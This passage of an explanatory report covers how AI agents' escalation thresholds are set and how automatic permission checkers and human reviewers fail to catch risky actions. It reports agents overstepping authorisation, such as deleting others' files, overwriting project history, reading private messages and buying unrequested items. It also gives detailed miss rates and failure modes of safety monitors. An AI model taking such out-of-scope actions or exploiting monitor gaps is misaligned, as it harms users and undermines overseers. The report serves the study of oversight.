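Banks in the United States already face penalties for only one of the two errors. They must report transactions that look like money laundering. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering, but doesn't fine it for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when these fines get large.

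In the model, a bank first decides whether to pay for a check on a transaction. The check gives an imperfect signal, and the bank then decides whether to pay for filing a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. In the terms used above, a is the cost of filing a report, and b is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government uncovers the laundering.

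Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of transactions are laundering and the check gives the right signal 90% of the time. A check costs $50, a report costs $100, and the government would uncover 2% of unreported laundering.

- If the fine is below about $38,000, the bank saves money by not checking at all.
- Between $38,000 and $410,000, it checks every transaction and reports only the suspicious ones, as the government wants.
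- Above $410,000, it reports everything. A transaction with a clean signal is still laundering 1.2% of the time, and at that level even this small risk costs more than a report.

When the bank reports everything, the reports carry no information. The government then prosecutes no more laundering than it would with no fines, even though the bank has paid for all the checks and reports. Very high fines are therefore worse than none. An agent that escalates every action likewise doesn't help reviewers tell which ones deserve attention.

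Takáts finds US figures that fit the model. Fines and restitution payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. The agency that collects the reports complained of "defensive filing", in which banks filed reports to protect themselves, whether or not they suspected wrongdoing. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because it consists of a few national trends and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

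Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used detailed records of inspections and reports to compare changes in Italian banks' reporting. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with the model, in which pressure improves reporting until the fines become too high. So a rise in reports, or in escalations, isn't enough to show that a penalty has gone too far unless someone also checks their quality.

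Takáts proposes lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee works because every extra report makes the others less informative, a harm that the bank would otherwise ignore. The government could return the fee revenue to the banking industry as a whole, so that the fee changes behaviour without adding to the industry's costs.

The same idea would work for the liable vendor in the table. If it owes $400 for each error and also pays the shop $4 for each escalation, its preferred threshold drops from 1 to 0.99. Charging the vendor $4.04 for each false escalation and nothing for the others leads to the same threshold, but the two companies have to agree on which escalations were false.

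Less intuitively, the model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more, which already raises the bank's risk of a fine. Similarly, if a shop starts auditing its agent's work more thoroughly, the vendor can expect to pay more under the same contractual penalty per error, so it will prefer a higher threshold.

### Who should decide

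Panigrahi wrote in August 2026 that companies usually let either the supplier or IT set the threshold, depending on which one installed the system. In Panigrahi's view, both have other priorities, and neither knows what a false escalation costs on a particular production line or what a missed error risks in scrap, downtime or injury. Setting the threshold is more like setting a manufacturing tolerance than configuring software, and two plants can differ in what counts as routine. Panigrahi wants operations to decide the threshold, with IT and the supplier only helping to carry out that decision.

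Panigrahi's article is an argument rather than a study. It cites surveys on how many manufacturers plan to use agents, but has no data comparing thresholds set by operations with those set by anyone else. Panigrahi also helps run a supplier. The article argues that customers should have control, which benefits a supplier when something goes wrong because the customer is responsible for the setting, even though it may seem to go against the supplier's interest.

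The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, has a companion report on agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide responsibility for human intervention between developers and deployers. Developers build the mechanisms that let an agent pause and ask, and use data on its performance to decide when it needs fewer approvals. Deployers, the organisations that use the agent, set the thresholds for intervention according to their own circumstances and tolerance for risk.

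This division matches what each side knows, but the two jobs overlap. If a developer decides that an agent has earned the right to work with fewer approvals, it effectively lowers the deployer's threshold. The report doesn't settle whose decision prevails when the developer and deployer disagree, though it acknowledges that no single party controls the whole system and that methods for pricing agents' failures and assigning responsibility for them are still at an early stage.

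Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the more pressing problem is how much work falls on the person using the agent. They say oversight should be a joint effort, but that the burden now falls "almost entirely on users", who lack the tools to do it well. They want developers to build interfaces that keep reviewers alert, and deployers to provide training, breaks and rotation between tasks. Much of this would raise the cost of an escalation for the companies while making each review more useful. If nobody budgets for reviewers' fatigue, everyone except the reviewers is working with too low a value for the escalation cost, a.

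In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) care more about making the choice explicit. They recommend setting thresholds by openly weighing missed problems, false alarms, delays and reviewers' workload against one another, naming an owner for escalations, and recording what triggered each one. They want the triggers designed by specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling. That would help with the calculation, but a specialist who reports to the head of customer service will probably use that manager's figures for a and b.

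### Does the case for operations hold up?

Panigrahi is right that local knowledge matters. Suppose a vendor ships one default threshold of 0.99 to two customers who each pay $4 for a review. An error costs one of them $40 and the other $4,000. The best thresholds are 0.9 for the first and 0.999 for the second, so the default sends the first customer too many escalations and lets too many errors through at the second. The vendor can't correct this without knowing the costs, and the people who handle complaints and repairs are likely to know them best.

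A manager may know the full cost of an error but still set the threshold according to the share they bear. Operations managers often have targets for how many cases their teams finish, and every escalation counts against those targets. Suppose a manager bears $100 of an error that costs $400. If a target makes a $4 review feel like an $8 one, the manager's preferred threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.92. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny, and separating the person who oversees an agent from anyone who benefits when its work goes through. A head of customer service with a target for closed cases would not meet the second recommendation as the agent's overseer, because they benefit when its work goes through.

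The problem is worse when the harm falls on people outside the company. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop keeps the money unless the customer complains. For operations, the b of such an error can be negative, so operations profits from the mistake and has no financial reason to escalate. On an assembly line, a bad decision by the agent often comes back to the same plant as scrap or downtime. Panigrahi's argument is strongest there, because operations pays for most of both errors. It is weakest in work such as lending or claims handling, where an applicant may bear most of the cost of a wrong refusal.

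Operations also needs to know how often the agent is wrong, but its local knowledge helps less here because missed errors leave so little evidence. Panigrahi cites Raymond Perrault, co-chair of Stanford's AI Index report, as saying that organisations generally lack a working measure of how reliable a system needs to be in a given setting. Panigrahi takes this as a reason to set limits more carefully, but it also weakens the claim that operations is ready to set them. The vendor has seen the agent work for many customers and may know how often it is right when it reports 97% confidence, but not whether that rate holds for this shop's returns.

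Panigrahi's remedy is to track whether the cases the agent marks as uncertain are the ones that later need correcting. That would test the agent's estimates if someone also checked a sample of the cases it did not mark. The manager who orders such a check pays for it from the operations budget and must answer for any errors it finds.

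## Experiments on when models escalate and what automatic checkers miss

A model already has an escalation threshold before anyone with the authority to set one does so. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models from four families: OpenAI's GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Meta's Llama and Mistral's own models.

### The threshold a model comes with

The tasks came from large datasets of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what the people had done.

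Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case along with a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It then made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second turn, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The hints let the researchers vary how likely the model was to be right without relying on its own estimate of its accuracy. They plotted each model's escalation rate against its accuracy and fitted a straight line. They defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

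| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The last column uses the threshold formula to work out how costly an error would have to be, relative to a review, to justify each model's threshold. GPT-5-mini behaves as if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano as if it costs eleven times as much. A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line never drops to one half, so the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right, which no error cost could justify. Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while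 GPT-5-mini escalates less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

Choosing a model therefore also means choosing a threshold. Suppose the shop again handles 1,000 requests a day, at $4 a review and $40 an error. If the models' thresholds worked as strict cut-offs and the models were equally accurate, GPT-5-nano would escalate 300 requests and miss 7 errors, for $1,480. GPT-5-mini would escalate nothing and miss 67, for $2,680. Switching from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini lowers the shop's threshold by 38 points, even if its settings stay the same. If the vendor makes the switch, the shop may not know. Most companies now use newer models, so the table is better evidence of how widely models differ than of how any current model behaves.

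The researchers then removed the hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalates 20% of cases both without a hint and with a hint indicating 90% accuracy, it is acting as if it were 90% accurate. This self-estimate was higher than the true accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages can hide errors in self-estimates. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% nearly matches its true accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. Overconfident models also don't necessarily have a low threshold for acting without escalating. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, and still escalated most of the time. A company that wants to predict an agent's behaviour therefore has to measure both its self-estimate and its threshold.

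### Telling the model what errors cost

An operations manager could state in the agent's instructions how much a wrong answer costs relative to an escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, and counted how often each chose the lower-cost option. At that ratio, escalating costs less on average when the chance of a correct answer is below 75%.

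| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs had almost no effect on Qwen until the researchers also switched on its reasoning mode. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but made it more likely to act on them. So whether a manager's instruction has any effect can depend on a setting that the vendor or IT controls.

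Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98% of tests on every task, including the film task, which it was not trained on. Without the hints, its score fell to about 84% on the two tasks they retested, and to between 48% and 68% when errors cost four times as much as escalations. In those tests the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the calculation correctly. Training can teach an agent to calculate when to escalate, but somebody still has to measure how often the agent is right.

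### Anthropic's two-stage checker

Some vendors move the decision from the agent to an automatic checker, a second model that allows or blocks each action. The counterpart of a false escalation is then a false block, where the checker stops a correct action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes such a checker for its programming agent.

Actions that only read information skip the check, and so do edits to files in the project folder, which developers can review later. Everything else goes to a fast filter with instructions to block when in doubt. A second stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged before deciding.

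| | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The false block rates come from 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions, but the miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the full checker's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The rise in the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% amounts to five or six actions.

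The second stage is more worthwhile when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 1,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 81 false blocks (8.1% × 999) but adds an average of 0.104 misses (10.4% of one dangerous action). That is about 780 fewer false blocks for each extra miss, so the second stage is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about 780 times the harm of a false block. If one action in 100 is dangerous, that threshold drops to about 77.

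After a false block, the agent usually receives the reason and tries another way to do the task, without taking up a person's time. If a retry costs 5 cents in computing and delay, 780 of them cost $39, and the second stage loses money wherever a miss costs more than that. If every false block needed a $4 review, the limit would be about $3,100. Cheap false blocks are therefore a reason to check more strictly, whereas the second stage makes checking less strict.

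Anthropic's choice makes more sense when the agent has to retry many times. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person has to step in. At the first stage's rate, a session would reach twenty false blocks after about 235 correct actions, compared with 5,000 for the full checker. Some blocked tasks also can't be done any other way.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic made the checker the default for most subscribers in August 2026, after a trial with 1,053 paid testers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

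### The same checker on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the checker on requests whose limits are unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. In one, a user wants to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the queue also holds similar jobs that the agent must leave alone. A fixed rule determines which targets are allowed.

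| | All 253 actions | The 160 that reached the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions allowed | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |
| Authorised actions blocked | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the checker did not evaluate. The other 93 actions were file edits, which the checker skips by design, and 51 of them were unauthorised. Skipping file edits suits source code, which is easy to restore, but some project files in the benchmark recorded the state of running systems.

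The choice of tasks explains most of the rest. On the actions it did examine, the checker blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. Ji and colleagues had deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they warn against comparing their rates with Anthropic's. Anthropic's 52 cases are biased the other way, because they include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. Errors that nobody noticed are left out, and those are probably harder for a checker to spot too. The miss rate in ordinary use is therefore likely to be higher than 17% and far lower than 81%.

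When requests in the benchmark involved live or shared systems, the stakes were higher but the checker had no better information. Its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Overall, the agent finished 32.8% of tasks safely with the checker and 29.7% without it.

### Stating what the agent may touch

A newer experiment suggests that the checkers lacked information more than ability. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 requests on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code in November 2026. Claude Code's checker allowed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's allowed 93% and Qwen Code's allowed 80%.

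The researchers then replayed the recorded actions under different conditions. Stronger checking models from the same vendors didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in a separate set, up from 23. Giving the checkers more information about each target, such as its owner, didn't reduce misses overall.

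The reason is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help a checker that hasn't been told colleagues' files are off limits. So Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request, stating for example that the agent may delete only test files that belong to Alex and to the login component.

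| | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, as they did when the shop gave its agent the warehouse's scanning records. With the rule in place, extra information about the targets did help. In a common test across nine models, misses fell from 9% to 1%. The agents also behaved better, and none attempted an out-of-scope action when they redid all the tasks with the added sentence.

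These results are a best case, because Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the benchmark's answer key. Real users would forget some rules and get others wrong, and the experiment doesn't test incomplete rules. It does show that the missing information is what the people who do the work know, such as whose files an agent may delete, so a vendor can't supply it by building a better checker.

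A vendor's view of how much harm errors do can also override the rule. In one run, Codex's checker rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but allowed 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually because it judged the effects to be small or reversible. The vendor's checker, rather than the owner of the files, weighed the harm of a missed error against that of a false escalation.

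Sometimes a checker can't tell what a command will do. An instruction to clear out old build files may delete only those files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script that the checker doesn't read. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 pairs of tasks in which the same command is harmful in one version and harmless in the other. With a checker that saw only the command, harm still occurred in 44.1% of the dangerous tasks, and 52.0% of the harmless ones were blocked. Showing the checker the whole conversation cut harm to 17.6% but raised false blocks to 61.8%. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the checker both the conversation and what had changed. Harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%, and the trial run added no more than a second or two per command. The method works only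 for effects that stay inside the copy. A refund, for example, sends money out of the shop's account, so it can't be tried first unless the payment company offers a test mode.

### Guarantees on one risk

Where the signal can't be improved, a company may at least want a guarantee, for example that no more than 5% of the answers it releases without review are wrong. Statisticians approach this problem through selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970. In a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv, the user picks a maximum error rate and the method finds the threshold that accepts as many cases as possible within that limit, though it doesn't guarantee how many that will be.

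A system that must keep its error rate low can end up releasing very few answers without review. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested a system in which one model answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Experts grade a set of pilot answers, and the method then releases answers without review only under rules for which the grades give strong evidence of an error rate below 5%. It released 2.5% of answers when it had few grades and 24% when it had many, which still left 76% for the experts to handle. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well below the 5% limit. The guarantee protects whoever relies on the answers, but the experts have to grade the pilot answers and handle the escalations.

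The need for so much grading follows from (1 − d)ᴺ, the chance of passing a sampling plan that allows no defects, with N now a number of independent runs. To be 95% confident that an agent's failure rate is below d, a company sets this chance to 5% and therefore needs

N = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − d)

clean runs. That is 59 runs for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for the 0.1% that Tian Pan's blog post suggests for refunds. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this formula to criticise systems that let an agent work unattended after ten approved runs. An agent that fails a quarter of the time still gets through ten runs without a failure about 6% of the time. The paper's other objection is more damaging. If a reviewer was stopping the bad actions, a record of clean runs is evidence about the reviewer, and the company is about to remove the reviewer.

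Small changes in the limit on average loss from unreviewed actions can greatly change how many actions are escalated. In simulations in *CASEL* (2026), the agent carried out 69.1% of actions directly under a limit of 0.015, but only 62.3% under a limit of 0.014. No lower limit could be certified, even with 40,000 test runs. The true loss at the 0.015 limit was only 0.0048, so most of the extra escalations were due to statistical caution rather than a need for more safety.

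A company can cap false alarms instead, but then the share of errors missed depends on the type of alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms on a model solving mathematics problems. With the limit on false alarms near 30%, alarms that used a separate checking model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while alarms that used the solving model's own word-by-word confidence caught about half. A vendor could truthfully guarantee the same limit on false alarms for both types.

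A system can cap both errors if it sends uncertain cases to people. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) sets one limit on bad work accepted automatically and another on good work rejected automatically, and a person judges everything in between. Its guarantee fails when many cases come from the same task, because they tend to go wrong together. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* also requires the system to handle a minimum share of cases itself. A factory can meet two such demands by drawing a larger sample, but an agent has only one case and one estimate, so there may be no threshold that satisfies both. The company must then find a better signal or give up one of its demands.

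Local data make any of these methods safer, and a modest amount can be enough. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, studied a cheap model that grades answers and passes uncertain ones to an expensive model. When they set the threshold using the best estimate from about 100 labelled local cases, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy was about 45%. Using a cautious lower bound from the same cases cut that risk to about 5% but led to more escalations. For the shop, labelling 100 cases means having a clerk check 100 finished refunds, which costs $400 at $4 each.

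## Experiments on how false escalations affect human reviewers

The calculations so far used a fixed catch rate for reviewers, regardless of how many requests they had to answer. If false escalations make reviewers less attentive, a company that raises its threshold to be safe can let more wrong actions take effect.

This could happen at the shop. At the 80% threshold, the agent escalates 100 requests, of which 40 are wrong. At 95%, it escalates 300, of which 60 are wrong. Suppose the clerks stop 80% of the errors in the short queue but only 60% in the long one. They stop 32 errors at the lower threshold and 36 at the higher one. The shop therefore pays $800 for 200 more reviews and prevents four more errors, worth $160. If the catch rate in the long queue fell below 53%, more errors would get through at the higher threshold than at the lower one.

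The clerks stop 12 of the 20 additional errors, but they miss 8 that they would have caught in the shorter queue. Those 8 errors cost $320, which adds $1.60 to the $4 cost of each extra review. Whoever raised the threshold might not have to pay for the extra reviews or the missed errors.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through. The safest policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the result depends on whether real reviewers tire in a similar way.

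### The trial with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a trial that directly measured how often reviewers catch dangerous commands. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to Claude Code's automatic checker.

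| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the checker stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so they did worst on the commands that only they could have stopped.

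People who review face recognition matches have a similar problem. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people can catch many of the software's false matches. But the false matches that remain at the strictest setting, where the software makes the fewest errors, are harder for people to spot. Their detection rate there was less than half of what it was at looser settings.

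The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, in which repeated prompts make reviewers less careful. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared.

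Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failure. Even early in a session, testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands. If they had all kept up that rate, they would have stopped about 36 more commands out of 1,053.

Anthropic published the trial to support making the checker the default, and the design favoured the checker in some ways. The commands were clearly dangerous, the kind the checker was built to block, and it did much worse on the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench. The testers also had no code or data of their own to lose, and people may read more carefully when a mistake would delete their own work.

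The trial also measured only misses. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the checker blocked. The trial is good evidence that routine approval prompts stop few dangerous commands, but it can't show how much better the checker is overall, or what catch rate a shop should expect from clerks who are held responsible for the refunds they approve.

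### Older experiments on alarms and rare targets

Psychologists studied the same problem with alarms decades earlier, calling it the "cry-wolf effect". Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them. About 10% responded to all the alarms or to none.

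Matching works poorly for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. A student who answers a random quarter of the alarms misses three quarters of the true ones. Under Deming's inspection rule, answering all the alarms or none would cost less. A clerk who read requests in proportion to how often they turned out to be wrong would read 40% of the shop's queue at the 80% threshold and 20% at the 95% threshold.

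False alarms can also change what people do when an alarm is silent. Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, taking no precautions when it doesn't. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed problems should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

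Students without an alarm scored 3.03 on a standard measure of how well people tell failures from normal readings. Those whose alarm missed failures scored 2.61, and those whose alarm gave false alarms scored 2.04, so an alarm that sounded too often was worse than none. Students still responded to 93% of the true alarms, so the lower score wasn't mainly due to ignoring the alarm. They also reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms. In the shop example, a clerk would be making the same mistake by stopping a correct refund because the agent flagged it.

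While the alarm was silent, the students with false alarms also steered worse than those with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found the same asymmetry with 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3. A red cue warned that the digit was there and a green cue indicated that it wasn't. When 75% of the red cues were right instead of 95%, students stopped relying on the green cues too, although those were 90% accurate in both groups. Changing the accuracy of the green cues didn't change how students treated the red ones. If managers react the same way, an agent that asks too often will also lead them to recheck work that it didn't escalate.

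In both experiments, half the trials contained something to find. Wrong actions by an agent are usually much rarer, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*), the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing the target fell from 50% to 1%. Professionals are affected too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most such misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

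A higher threshold makes errors rarer in the queue. In the shop's example, the share of escalated cases that contain an agent error falls to under 7% when the agent escalates everything. Improving the agent can have the same effect. If it makes fewer mistakes but still escalates as often, the clerks will see fewer errors and probably miss a larger share of them.

### People supervising agents

In recent experiments with agents, people consistently missed many errors, but the results differ on whether fewer requests would help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a defect that the tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned that the tests covered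 only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have exposed few of the misses. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. More skilled programmers caught more defects, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

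Attention also seemed to fade quickly, perhaps after a single correct result. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers the clearest evidence against the fatigue account. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For another group, a model approved 8 harmless actions and escalated the other 10, including all 7 oversteps.

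The filter cut false escalations from 11 to 3 and saved time (120 seconds in total instead of 142), but it didn't improve the catch rate. People using it blocked 53.9% of the oversteps, compared with 59.6% in the group that had to review every action. The session may have been too short for fatigue to matter, since it lasted about 11 minutes and nobody saw more than 18 prompts. People may also have approved some oversteps because they wanted them, not by mistake. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as an overstep because nobody had asked for it.

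A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, blocking 97 of 245 oversteps, or 40%. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask first, and when it asked, they approved two thirds of the oversteps, even though they saw only 10.9 prompts on average. Yan argues that a rule to ask only postpones the decision. For example, a manager who writes "ask me before any refund over $100" still has to decide about each of those refunds.

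*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports results from more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players missed a third of them. They also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear a folder of build output. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

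| | Share of cases that were bad | Bad cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | One task in three (hidden defects) | 39% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% of commands | About two thirds |

The catch rate was lowest in the trial where bad cases were rarest, as the work on rare targets would predict. But the tasks, participants and warnings also differed, so rarity can't account for the whole gap. For example, the players knew they were looking for threats, while Anthropic's testers thought they were doing a coding job. Real approval queues are closer to Anthropic's trial, both in how rare bad cases are and in what reviewers think they are doing.

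*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people watch an agent use websites designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent, mostly because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. However, they also paid less attention to the rest of the page.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether reviewers lose skill over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of agents erodes the skills that oversight needs, because people who no longer do the work lose practice at judging it. If so, a clerk's catch rate could fall over months even with a short queue.

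### What restores attention

The obvious remedy is to send reviewers fewer, more important requests, and people like it. Of 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones rather than interrupt constantly. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested a few check-ins, placed where a model predicted they would save the most time. The 48 participants took 13.5% less time to finish tasks and repair the agent's mistakes than they did with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the check-ins. The experiment measured time rather than catch rates. Together with Yan's result and the low catch rate early in Anthropic's trial, these findings suggest that sending fewer requests reliably saves reviewers' time but may not help them catch many more errors.

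Reviewers also need to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In scalex.dev's game, players missed 52.5% of threats hidden behind familiar script names, compared with 28.4% of similar threats in the open. The game displayed the hidden code in a log just above the prompt, so putting evidence on the screen isn't enough if people have to look for it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants readily spotted defects when a failed test came with a comment explaining the problem.

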